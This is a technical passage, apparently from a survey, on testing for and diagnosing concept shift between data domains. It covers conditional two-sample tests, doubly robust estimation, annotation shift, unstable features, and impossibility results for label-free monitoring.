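- **Weighted tests** multiply the weight of each case from domain 2 by P₁(x)/P₂(x), so that both samples have the same mix of inputs. Any remaining difference between the joint distributions must then come from P(Y|X). These tests depend on a good estimate of the weights.
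- **Conformal tests**, such as one published by Hu and Lei in 2024, score how typical each case is of one domain compared with the other. They then check whether the two domains' scores have the same distribution after weighting. Hu and Lei's test needs estimates of density ratios for both P(X) and P(Y|X).
- **Kernel tests** use a similarity function, called a kernel, to compare the distributions of labels at each input. With a label of 0 or 1 and the simplest kernel, one of the measures that Moskvichev and colleagues study is the mean squared gap between the two domains' probabilities.

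Lee, Cha and Kim compared 12 tests on simulated data with 10 input variables, four of which had different averages in the two domains. When there was a concept shift, it added 0.5 to every label in one domain. The table gives results for six of the tests at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, where n is the sample size.

| Test | False alarms, n = 200 | False alarms, n = 2,000 | Shifts detected, n = 2,000 |
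|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal (Hu and Lei) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 68.8% |
| Conditional kernel (CMMD) | 6.4% | 5.6% | 49.0% |
| Conditional independence (GCM) | 4.2% | 4.4% | 70.2% |
| Conditional independence (RCIT) | 16.6% | 4.8% | 61.0% |
| Weighted kernel (MMD-q) | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Weighted classifier (CLF) | 5.4% | 2.4% | 8.8% |

The two weighted tests almost never detected the shift, because some inputs were far more common in one domain than in the other and their weights were hard to estimate. When Lee, Cha and Kim limited all inputs to a narrow range, both tests detected at least 99% of shifts at n = 2,000. But the classifier test then had a false-alarm rate of 21.6% at n = 200. On real superconductor data with 81 input variables, several weighted tests also had too many false alarms when a linear model estimated the weights, but far fewer when a more flexible model did.

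In *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates with 100 input variables whose averages all differed slightly between domains. With 1,000 cases per domain, two versions of the conformal test had false-alarm rates of 39.8% and 53.2% instead of 5%. Two other versions stayed near 5%, but they practically never detected noisier labels in one domain, the change Gao and colleagues were looking for.

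Their own test is close to a direct comparison of source models. For each domain, they train a model that can generate random labels for a given input. They run each model on the other domain's inputs and compare the generated labels with the real ones. The test multiplies the two discrepancies, so when the concept is the same, an error in one model does little harm if the other model is good. The test requires that the two domains' inputs overlap and that the models improve quickly enough as the sample grows.

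In the setting with 100 variables, the two practical versions of this test had false-alarm rates of 4.0% and 5.0%. They detected a doubling of the label noise in 31% and 49% of trials, and a tripling in almost all of them. But in an easier setting, with five input variables and a shift of 0.2 in the average label, the test detected the shift in only about 10% of trials, compared with 33% to 99% for the conformal tests.

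Other tests suit more specific questions. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) tests whether the expected label is the same at particular inputs, which could show where two domains differ. Its guarantees hold for finite samples, but only if the kernel model can represent the true relation. The test in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) is for two labels given to the same inputs, as when two radiologists read the same X-rays, so P(X) cannot differ.

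### DetectShift

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, introduce DetectShift, which tests for several kinds of shift and measures them on the same scale. It uses the identity

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X),

where each term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target domain from the source domain, and the last is the excess log loss between perfect models. DetectShift estimates the other two with classifiers that try to tell the domains apart, one using inputs and labels and the other using only inputs. It then subtracts.

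DetectShift tests for a change in P(Y|X) by first training a model Q on labelled cases from both domains to predict the label from the input. It then replaces each label in the target's test set with a random draw from Q, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. Because this keeps the inputs in their own domains, unlike shuffling domain labels, a difference in P(X) does not invalidate the test. The test also requires that all of the target's inputs be possible in the source domain.

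The weak point is Q. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most the nominal level plus the distance between Q and the true P(Y|X), measured over the whole test set. This distance can be large even if Q is only slightly wrong. If 100 test patients each have a 50% risk and Q gives each a 55% risk, the distance is 0.05 for one patient but about 0.38 for all 100 together. With a nominal level of 5%, the false-alarm rate could then be as high as 43% without violating the guarantee.

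In simulations with 2,500 test cases per domain, Maia Polo and colleagues found false-alarm rates close to 5%, and a change in P(X) did not trigger the test for P(Y|X). But Q was a linear model with normally distributed noise, the same form as the simulated relation, so the result doesn't show how the test performs when Q is too simple.

In a more realistic test on handwritten digits, Maia Polo and colleagues used the MNIST collection as the source and mixed in a growing share of images from another collection, USPS. DetectShift detected a change in P(X) but not in P(Y|X), as expected, since a digit means the same in both collections. Reweighting the training data to account for the change in P(X) then improved a classifier's predictions on the mixed data.

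### The parallel with treatment effects

Medical researchers face the same statistical problem when they estimate how much a treatment helps patients with particular characteristics. A common method is to fit one regression to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then subtract:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

Künzel and colleagues call this the T-learner, with T for "two". If the domain replaces the treatment, it is the same as comparing two source models. Interpreting the difference causally requires further assumptions, but Kennedy (2020) notes in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* that his results on the difference between two regressions hold even if those assumptions fail.

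The T-learner's weakness is that it optimizes the estimate of each function rather than of their difference. In Kennedy's example, both groups follow the same irregular curve, but the treated group makes up 90% of the cases on the right and 10% of those on the left. With about 500 cases per group, a standard smoothing method makes different errors in the two groups. Subtracting the fitted curves then gives a complicated function, although the true difference is zero everywhere.

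Doubly robust estimators correct the subtraction by using the models' errors on real labels. Let A be 1 for a case from domain 2 and 0 for a case from domain 1, and let π̂(x) be the estimated propensity. Kennedy's DR-learner works as follows:

1. Estimate the propensity and the two regressions on part of the data.
2. For each remaining case, compute

   φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + [(A − π̂(X)) / (π̂(X)(1 − π̂(X)))] × (Y − μ̂_A(X)).

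3. Fit a new regression that predicts φ from X. Its output is the estimated difference between the domains.

The first part of φ is the T-learner's estimate. The second is the error of the case's own domain model, with a weight of 1/π̂ for domain 2 and −1/(1 − π̂) for domain 1. On average, the error that remains in φ at an input x is

(π − π̂) × [(μ₁ − μ̂₁)/π̂ + (μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − π̂)].

This is zero if the propensity is right or if both regressions are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If all of them are slightly wrong, the remaining error is a product of two small errors.

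The correction fully removes the false difference between the two straight lines. At x = 1, the true value is 1, but the line from domain 1 gives 4/3 and the line from domain 2 gives 1/3, so the T-learner estimates a difference of −1. The propensity is 1/2 on the shared range. A case from domain 2 has φ = −1 + 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3, and a case from domain 1 has φ = −1 − 2 × (1 − 4/3) = −1/3. The average is 0, which is the true difference, and it is also 0 at every other input between 1 and 2.

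In 500 simulations of Kennedy's example, doubly robust estimates had about a hundredth of the T-learner's squared bias. Moskvichev and colleagues found a similar benefit when the domains really differed. The relations in both domains contained a wave that their model could not fit, but they differed by a simple curve, 0.5x². Subtracting two separate fits did not recover this curve, while a doubly robust estimate with a known propensity came close.

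Doubly robust estimation needs labels from both domains and still needs their inputs to overlap. Like the usual weights for covariate shift, the weights 1/π̂ and 1/(1 − π̂) can become very large for inputs that are rare in one domain. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) suggests a normalised version of the DR-learner for small samples and groups of very different sizes, where extreme weights make the estimates unstable.

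## Why the label relationship differs

Suppose the gap between two source models at some input remains after all these checks, so that P(Y|X) does differ there. The difference could have several causes, each requiring a different repair.

### Five causes of the same gap

Hospital A's model gives a patient with a high blood marker a 60% risk of illness. Suppose a second hospital's model gives the same patient 40%, and each model is exactly right about its own hospital's records. The table shows five ways this could happen.

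| Cause | What differs at the second hospital | Recorded as ill, among patients with a high marker | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prevalence | Only 10% of patients are ill, not 20%, but illness affects the marker in the same way | 150 of 375 | correct the probabilities for the new share of ill patients |
| Annotation shift | Doctors record only clear cases, so 50 of the 150 ill patients count as well | 100 of 250 | agree on one standard and relabel |
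| Acquisition shift | The machine reads too high, which adds 150 patients to the high group, only 10 of them ill | 160 of 400 | adjust the machine or its readings |
| Unrecorded variable | At both hospitals the risk is 80% for older patients and 20% for younger ones, but a third of the high group is older, not two thirds | 40% | record age |
| Unstable feature | A drug raises the marker. Hospital A gives it mostly to patients who turn out to be ill, and the second hospital gives it more widely | 100 of 250 | rely on other inputs |

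The cause also determines which number a doctor should use. If prevalence has halved, 40% is the right risk at the second hospital, and the correction for label shift turns A's 60% into 40% without retraining. If the doctors there record only clear cases, 40% is the chance that they will record the disease, but by A's standard 60% of these patients are still ill. Adapting A's model to the new labels would then make it worse at finding the disease.

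If age is missing, neither number is much use for an individual patient, whose risk is either 80% or 20%. The best fix is to record the missing variable, as with English proficiency in the census data. When nobody can collect the variable, general information about the domain may help. Zeng and colleagues added Wikipedia text about each state's economy to the input of a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. Across 2,550 pairs of states, this raised the F1 score by an average of 1.4 points compared with fine-tuning on a few labelled cases alone.

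The causes overlap. The drug in the last row is also an unrecorded variable, for instance, and recording it would be another repair.

### The true state and the recorded label

*A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a TU Delft student thesis by Ianatchkova (2026), distinguishes the patient's actual condition, Y_true, from the label someone recorded, Y_label. Both are usually written as Y. Annotation shift is a change in P(Y_label|Y_true), acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Y_true), and prevalence shift is a change in P(Y_true). Castro, Walker and Glocker distinguished the same three shifts in 2020, but did not use separate symbols for the condition and its label.

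If the recorded label depends only on the true state t, the three parts combine as

P(Y_label = y | x) = Σ P(y|t) P(x|t) P(t) / Σ P(x|t) P(t),

where both sums run over the possible true states. A change in any of the three factors can change the left side, which is all that two source models estimate. The drug that raises the marker changes P(x|t) too, although the machine works as before.

Annotation shift is therefore hard to establish from inputs and labels alone. In Ianatchkova's example, a radiologist seems to grade images from an unfamiliar scanner more strictly, although only the appearance of the disease has changed. A change in P(Y_label|X) can be attributed to annotation shift only if P(X|Y_true) is the same in both domains and prevalence is similar. Prevalence alone can change P(Y_label|X), as at hospital C. Better evidence would come from something closer to the true state, such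 as expert consensus, an independent measurement or the patient's later history.

### Testing in both directions

Ianatchkova's method looks for indirect signs in three places. A domain classifier tests whether the inputs differ, a simple count shows whether the shares of each label differ, and a model from each domain makes predictions in both. The main measure of the models' errors is

net direction = P(prediction above label) − P(prediction below label).

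With labels of 0 and 1, a prediction is above the label if the model says 1 and the label is 0. Adding the cases where both are 1 to each term leaves the difference unchanged, so

net direction = share predicted positive − share labelled positive.

Suppose domain B has the same inputs as A but labels milder cases as positive. A's model then predicts too few positives by B's standard, so the net direction from A to B should be negative. B's model predicts too many by A's standard, so the net direction from B to A should be positive. If B is stricter than A, both signs reverse.

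Ianatchkova tested the idea on simulated patients. Severity in domain A follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a patient counts as positive if severity is at least 0. The model's input is severity plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the values that ideal models would produce for three of the simulated changes, and for a fourth case in which the noise has a standard deviation of 2.

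| Change in domain B | Domain classifier accuracy | A's model on B | B's model on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive from −0.7, not 0 | 50% | −0.26 | +0.28 |
| Mean severity 0.7, not 0 | 62% | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Measured severity 1 lower | 67% | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| Mean severity 0.7, noisier input in both domains | 56% | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The first row is the annotation shift. The thesis's text describes this case with the signs reversed, as if A's model over-predicted on B. That contradicts both the definition of net direction and the thesis's results on hip X-rays.

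Ianatchkova concludes that annotation shift produces a strong reversal between the two directions and prevalence shift a weak one. The last row shows that this depends on how clearly the input reveals the true state. When the input reveals little, a good model relies heavily on prevalence, and a change in prevalence alone produces a large reversal. For example, A's model calls 15% of hospital C's patients ill when 4% are, a net direction of +0.11. C's model calls none of A's patients ill when 20% are, which gives −0.20. A domain classifier that sees only the marker would be right at most 55% of the time, so this pure prevalence shift could easily be mistaken for annotation shift.

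Acquisition shift can produce the same reversal, as the third row shows. Only the domain classifier then gives a warning.

### The hip X-ray experiment

The thesis's more realistic test used hip X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research collection. Experts had graded each hip for osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and experts often disagree about its lower grades. Ianatchkova used 4,708 images for training, 1,008 for validation and 1,008 for testing, and kept each person's images in the same set. In domain A, grades of 2 and above counted as positive, and about 7% of hips were positive.

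Domain B consisted of the same images with one of four changes:

- a lower threshold, so that grade 1 also counted as positive
- a different mix of patients, with 80% of the grade 0 hips removed
- the lower threshold and the different mix together
- blurred images with less contrast, as from an older scanner

For each change, Ianatchkova trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on each domain. A's model had a net direction of 0.12 on its own domain, so 0.12 is the baseline for the other values.

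| Change in domain B | Domain classifier accuracy | A's model on B | B's model on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Fewer grade 0 hips | 0.53 | small | small, similar |
| Both | – | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| Blur and lower contrast | 1.0 | positive | positive |

With the lower threshold, net direction fell in one direction and rose in the other, matching the signs in the derivation. The blurred images were easy to recognise but produced no reversal, and the models still ranked hips about as well as before.

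The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. By the identity for 0/1 labels, a baseline of 0.12 means that A's model classified about 19% of hips as positive when only 7% were. Lowering the threshold changed neither that model nor the images, so its predictions stayed the same. The fall of 0.14 from A to B is therefore just the rise in positive labels, from 7% to about 21%, which could have been found by counting the labels, without any model.

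The reverse direction is more informative. B's model classified about 25% of A's images as positive, compared with 19% for A's own model. This 6-point difference has the expected sign, but only repeated training runs could show whether it exceeds chance. When both the threshold and the mix of patients changed, B's model on A had a net direction of 0.09. Ianatchkova counts the contrast between −0.24 and 0.09 as a sign of annotation shift, but both values are below the baseline of 0.12.

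The domains were also artificial. A domain classifier cannot tell two domains apart when both contain the same images. Real hospitals differ in scanners, patients and grading habits at once, and a classifier can usually tell their images apart, as Rafferty and Rajan found for chest X-rays. In Ianatchkova's framework, annotation shift cannot be identified from the data alone if the images differ in a way that affects signs of the disease and nobody can safely remove that difference.

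Net direction also detects only labelling differences that mostly go one way, because two labellers can disagree often and still give similar numbers of positive labels. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three programs that check whether a language model's answers are harmful. ShieldGemma flagged 17% of answers and Llama Guard 14%, so the net direction between them would be only 0.03. But ShieldGemma's kappa with each of the other two programs was below 0.5.

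### Predict then Interpolate

In another of Ianatchkova's simulations, a feature unrelated to the disease carried a trace of the label in domain B. Accuracy across domains fell substantially, and removing the feature restored it. This was easy because the simulation had created the feature. With real data, somebody first has to find out which features are unstable, and that is the purpose of *Predict then Interpolate*, the method behind the earlier example of two environments with the same best rule. It has three stages:

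1. Train one classifier in each environment.
2. Run each classifier on every other environment, and split that environment's cases into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a final classifier to minimise its loss on whichever of these groups it does worst on.

Stage 3 protects against every mixture of the groups, because a mixture's loss is an average of the group losses and cannot exceed the worst of them. In some mixture, the unstable feature is uncorrelated with the label, so a classifier that has to do well on all mixtures gains little from using it.

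Such a mixture exists because the correlation reverses among one model's mistakes. Suppose a feature x2 matches the label in 90% of cases in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2, and both labels are equally common. Bao and colleagues treat a classifier as if it drew its labels at random, using the probabilities it has learned. If x2 is the only input, model 1 gives the label that matches x2 a probability of 0.9. Its mistakes in environment 2 are then of two kinds:

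- x2 matches the true label, but the model draws the other one: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of all cases.
- x2 does not match the true label, and the model follows x2: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all cases.

x2 contradicts the label in 69% of the mistakes, and the correlation between x2 and the label among those mistakes is −0.38. In environment 1, mistakes where x2 matches the label and mistakes where it contradicts the label would each make up 9% of all examples, so the correlation would be zero. Model 2 gives x2 too little weight for environment 1, so x2 matches the label in 69% of its mistakes there.

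The proof that the correlation must reverse assumes that each classifier has learned its own environment's P(Y|X) and that both labels are equally common in both environments. It also assumes that the unstable feature is independent of the stable ones among cases with the same label. Finally, the unstable feature's distribution, averaged over the two labels, must be the same in both environments. Without the independence condition, Bao and colleagues can prove only bounds on the correlation, not its sign. The method also requires each classifier to make some mistakes in the other environment.

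The first tests used artificial features. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its label 90% of the time in environment 1, 80% in environment 2 and 10% in the test data. In the others, the task was to judge whether a beer review was positive about the beer's look, aroma or palate, and an added word was the unstable feature instead of colour. The table gives the correlation between the unstable feature and the label, followed by accuracy on the test data. The last column is for a model trained with knowledge of the unstable feature.

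| Task | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Model 1's mistakes in environment 2 | Ordinary training on all data | Predict then Interpolate | Feature known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.10 | 14.3% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| Look | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.80 | 61.0% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Aroma | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.93 | 52.0% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Palate | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.92 | 46.7% | 61.5% | 66.3% |

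The correlation reversed in all four tasks, and the method's accuracy was within 5 points of the accuracy of the model trained with knowledge of the feature. The settings were chosen without data from the test environment, as an operator would have to do.

The results were less consistent on natural data. In one task, models had to tell from a paper's abstract whether it reports cancer risk for people with a gene mutation, and the environments were papers with and without a mention of breast cancer. The correlation took opposite signs in the groups for 13 of 15 other diseases. In another task, models had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with women and men as the environments, and the signs were opposite for 22 of 38 attributes. Bao and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group for each attribute and averaged it across attributes. The method scored 74.2% on the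 abstracts and 87.0% on the photographs, compared with 67.3% and 84.3% for training on groups defined by environment and label. For people wearing hats, however, a rival method did better on the worst group.

The photographs also show a mistake with a different cause. 24% of the women were blond but only 2% of the men, and the model trained on men called every woman dark-haired because so few of the men were blond. Its mistakes were all the blond women, and a group with only one label has no correlation between label and feature to examine. A sequel, *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022), compares right and wrong predictions among cases with the same label. For example, if a classifier uses the background to tell camels from cows, the camels it gets right will mostly stand in deserts, and those it gets wrong are likely to stand on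 grass.

A mistake alone does not show concept shift. Real classifiers usually choose the most probable label rather than drawing one at random, so in the example with 90% and 80%, both models would always follow x2. Every mistake they made, even in their own environment, would be a case where x2 contradicts the label. The same would happen if the two environments were identical. As with the excess cross-loss, the fair comparison is with the mistakes that environment 2's own model makes on the same cases.

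Avoiding an unstable feature can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier two-environment example, a classifier that uses only the stable feature is right 80% of the time in both environments, while one that follows the unstable feature is right 100% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Giving up that accuracy makes sense only if the unstable feature's correlation with the label may be much weaker in deployment. It would be the wrong response to an annotation shift. If two hospitals disagree only about how to label mild cases, signs of mild disease have an unstable correlation with the label, but a doctor would not want a model to ignore them.

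### Hate speech under six definitions

Text moderation has the same problem, because people define hate speech in different ways. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2025) trained two types of language model, fBERT and RoBERTa, on six English datasets, each with its own definition. They used five random starts for each type and ran all the models on the same texts.

One set of texts contained 285 sentences that were offensive but not hateful, such as insults to an individual. Three of the datasets have a separate class for offensive or abusive language. Models trained on the Davidson dataset put about half of the sentences in that class, and models trained on the Founta dataset put about 60% there. Models trained on HateXplain classified about three quarters of the sentences as neither offensive nor hateful.

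Khurana and colleagues also tested each model on hateful texts from the other datasets. The table shows the share of these texts that the fBERT models classified as hateful for two of the datasets.

| Training data | Hateful texts from HateXplain | Hateful texts from Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 53% | – |
| Founta | 60% | 47% |
| Measuring Hate Speech (MHSC) | 52% | 54% |
| HateXplain | – | 23% |
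| Talat and Hovy | 16% | 49% |
| Dynamically Generated (DGHS) | 95% | 90% |

Datasets with similar definitions of hate speech did not transfer better to each other, so differences in definition do not seem to explain why the label relationship differs. DGHS and the Talat and Hovy dataset cover the same aspects of hate speech in Khurana and colleagues' breakdown, except for which groups count as targets. Yet the model trained on DGHS detected 67% of the hateful texts in the Talat and Hovy dataset, while the model trained on Talat and Hovy detected only 7% of those in DGHS.

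The mix of training data explains part of the gap. Hateful texts make up 54% of DGHS but only 5% to 32% of the other datasets, and a model that flags more texts will also catch more of the hateful ones. When Khurana and colleagues made DGHS less balanced, its model did significantly worse on the other datasets.

Some models also departed from their own dataset's definition. DGHS excludes attacks on dominant groups, but models trained on it flagged attacks on white people as hateful. The word "white" had become a misleading clue because 746 of the 1,140 training texts that contained it were labeled hateful, many because they claimed white superiority.

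Other studies isolate the effect of the definition or the labeller by keeping the texts fixed. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compared four moderation models' predictions with and without each dataset's definition of hate speech. Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of predictions. In one case, 7.9% of predictions changed from wrong to right and 11.2% from right to wrong, but macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, changed by only 0.7 points.

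*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared crowd workers' labels for 1.25 million news comments with labels from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell slightly in the crowd's. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise in Haiku's labels.

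A source model trained on Haiku's labels would therefore probably treat "you" as a sign of toxicity, and one trained on the crowd's labels would do so much less. Comparing the two models would make "you" look like an unstable feature, although the texts are the same and only the labeller has changed. Yue and Vance fix this by having people label a chosen sample of comments to correct the labels. In their tests, a thousand such labels were enough to rule out the rise that appeared in Haiku's labels.

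## What disagreement proves when deployment labels are missing

A hospital that has just installed a diagnostic model may have thousands of patient records but no confirmed diagnoses. It can still run several source models on those records and count how often they disagree. The count sets a minimum for how often the models are wrong, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong or why.

### A minimum for the error rates

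Suppose models f_A and f_B give different labels to a share d of the deployment inputs. A case has only one true label y, which cannot match two different predictions, so for every case

1[f_A(x) ≠ y] + 1[f_B(x) ≠ y] ≥ 1[f_A(x) ≠ f_B(x)].

Averaging over all cases gives

error(f_A) + error(f_B) ≥ d.

If two models disagree on a fraction d of cases, their error rates add up to at least d, so at least one model is wrong on at least d/2 of cases. For example, if they disagree on 12% of cases, at least one is wrong on at least 6%. This holds for any two models and any kind of shift.

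With two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong wherever they disagree. Their error rates therefore add up to d + 2c, where d is the share of cases on which they disagree and c is the share that both get wrong. Measuring c requires labels.

Suppose 12% of hospital E's patients have a high blood marker. A's model predicts illness only for these patients, and D's model predicts that everyone is well, so the disagreement rate d is 12%. The models' error rates depend on which hospital's relationship between the marker and illness also holds at E.

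| P(Y\|X) at hospital E | Error of A's model | Error of D's model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as at A | 10.7% | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| same as at D | 27.2% | 20.0% | 47.2% |

Both sums are well above 12% because both models miss the ill patients who have a low marker. A's model is better in one row and D's in the other, although the inputs and the disagreement are the same in both rows.

The bound also doesn't show that concept shift is the cause. Two models from the same hospital would also disagree on 12% of patients if each misdiagnosed 6.4% independently of the other. The within-domain baseline can rule out this explanation for the gap between A and D, but it doesn't establish what is true at E.

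A similar bound applies to predicted probabilities. For a patient with a high marker, A's model predicts a 60% risk and D's model predicts 20%, so at least one of them is off by 20 percentage points or more, whatever the true risk at E. With several models, at most one group of agreeing models can be right about an input, so if five models split three to two, at least two are wrong.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

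No method can identify the failing model from the same data. Two worlds could have exactly the same distribution of deployment inputs but different true labels. Suppose the labels all match f_A's predictions in world 1 and f_B's predictions in world 2. Then f_A is perfect in world 1 and wrong about a share d of cases in world 2.

A label-free monitor can use the labelled source data, the source models and the unlabelled deployment inputs. All of these are the same in both worlds, so the monitor's output has the same distribution in both. If it raises an alarm about f_A 5% of the time in world 1, where the alarm is false, it also raises one only 5% of the time in world 2, where f_A fails. More unlabelled inputs or computing power would not help.

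The argument also limits how well any combination of the models can do. Where f_A and f_B disagree, every prediction is wrong in at least one of the two worlds. A new predictor's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. If there are only two labels, choosing f_A or f_B with equal probability gives an expected error rate of exactly d/2 in both worlds, and no method has a lower worst-case error rate.

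If the inputs differ slightly between the worlds, a monitor can do slightly better than chance:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ.

Here δ is the total variation distance between the two worlds' distributions over input batches, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a limit of this form for monitors that pool a model's estimates of its own errors. Such a monitor had an AUC of 0.955 with batches of 10,000 corrupted photographs. When only the photographs' labels changed, its AUC was exactly 0.5, as the argument implies.

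Sanderink's main application is a model that ranks stocks. Pooled error estimates barely identified the days when it did badly, with an AUC of about 0.55. An index based on the model's past success, which requires knowing actual returns, reached 0.72.

The correct labels may also differ from both models' predictions. The models from hospitals A and B agree on every patient, so the lower bound on error from their disagreement is zero. Yet at hospital D both make more mistakes than a rule that calls everyone well. In general, even if all source models give an input the same label, another label could be correct without any change in the inputs. This could happen if a hospital adopted a new definition of a disease after all the source models had been trained.

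### The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

The two-worlds argument is also the core of a well-known result by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They study a learner that receives labelled cases from a source domain and unlabelled cases from a target domain. There are two possible labels, and success means coming close to the lowest target error that any classifier in a chosen class H can achieve. They consider three assumptions:

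- P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues call this covariate shift.
- The inputs are similar, in the sense that any two classifiers in H disagree about equally often in both domains.
- Some classifier in H does well in both domains, so that λ, the lowest possible sum of its source and target errors, is small.

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| same P(Y\|X) and similar inputs | no |
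| same P(Y\|X) and small λ | no |
| similar inputs and small λ | yes |

The proof for the top row uses 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each domain, so simple classifiers can barely distinguish the two. The even points all have label 1 in one possible world and label 0 in another. Both worlds are consistent with an unchanged P(Y|X), because no point occurs in both domains. Any classifier's target error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

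Ben-David and colleagues prove the top row for any class with a finite VC dimension and infinitely many possible inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which a class can give every combination of labels. The middle row requires the class to contain, on some set of inputs, at least three different classifiers with nested positive regions, as with cutoffs on a single variable. In both cases, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling gives a target error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

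These theorems hold even without concept shift, because the source data provides no information about inputs it lacks. If P(Y|X) can also change, the two worlds can differ even on inputs that are common in the source.

In another of their examples, two models disagree on every target input. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each classifier predicts 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. In the source, the label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting the source cases to match the target moves the cutoff to 1, so the resulting model predicts 1 for all of them.

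If P(Y|X) is the same in the target, the reweighted model is perfect and the ordinary one is always wrong. If the labels above 0.9 have flipped, the reverse is true. The source data and target inputs are identical in both cases. Reweighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, can therefore replace a perfect model with one that is always wrong.

The combination that does work gives a bound for any classifier h in H:

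|target error(h) − source error(h)| ≤ λ + (distance between the inputs).

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the distance, but λ depends on the target's labels. Without those labels, we have to assume that one classifier would suit both domains, which rules out most harmful concept shifts.

Later work qualifies the pessimism. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the required sample can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of that sample can be unlabelled target cases, so unlabelled data can help. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people often read this kind of hardness result too broadly, because the proof it examines uses tasks that would be hard even without a shift. That objection doesn't apply to the odd and even points, because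 a single target label would settle the question.

### Even labels do not guarantee detection

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet et al., 2023) treats time as a third variable, T. P(Y|X) changes over time exactly when Y still depends on T once X is known. A monitor without labels observes only X and T. With enough data, some tests can detect any change in the inputs over time, but the data contain no information about how Y depends on T.

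The paper's terminology can hide this point because it uses "unsupervised" both for detecting a change in P(X) and for detecting a change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), even though the second task requires labels. Its statement that universal unsupervised detectors exist therefore does not contradict the two-worlds argument.

Most detectors that use labels monitor a model's loss, which can also miss concept shift. Suppose four inputs in a row are equally common, and the model must predict 1 to the left of a cutoff and 0 to the right. At first the labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, and later they are 0, 0, 0, 1. P(Y|X) has changed for half of the inputs, but both before and after the change, the best model predicts 0 everywhere and is wrong 25% of the time.

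Hinder and colleagues prove that P(Y|X) can change without changing the best classifier or its 0–1 loss, even if the labels contain no noise. This holds for every class of binary classifiers with a finite VC dimension v, on any set of more than 4(v + 1) inputs. They prove it by counting. For a cutoff, which has a VC dimension of 1, nine inputs are enough. These have 2⁹ = 512 possible labellings, but only 10 different cutoffs and 10 possible error counts, which make at most 100 combinations. Some different labellings must therefore share the same best cutoff and error count.

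One can also make the opposite mistake and infer concept shift where there is none. If the class contains more than 2^v classifiers, there is a set of at most v + 1 inputs for which changing their mix can change the best classifier while P(Y|X) stays the same. This is also why the two straight lines fitted to one curve differ.

A flexible enough model class avoids both problems in principle. With squared loss, finitely many periods and unlimited data, separate models for each period do better than one common model exactly when P(Y|X) changes. With limited data, the difficulties of testing for equal P(Y|X) return. Hinder and colleagues therefore recommend a class rich enough for the expected relationships but small enough to learn quickly.

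### When the inputs carry a trace

If the deployment domain has the same P(Y|X) as one of the source domains, some inference is possible without deployment labels. Where accurate source models all give an input the same label, that label is also the best one in deployment. Disagreement rates also limit excess error. If no two models disagree on more than 12% of inputs, no source model's error rate is more than 12 points above the best possible. At hospital E, for example, using D's model adds 2.4 points of error if E is like A, and using A's model adds 7.2 points if E is like D.

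Choosing the right model also requires assuming that the inputs contain evidence of which concept applies. Suppose E is known to resemble either A or C in every respect. Of its first 400 patients, about 100 would have a high marker if E were like A, and about 60 if it were like C. Chance variation is only about nine patients, so the count would nearly always show which hospital E resembles. Hospitals A and D both have 25% of patients with a high marker, so no number of patients would be enough to distinguish them.

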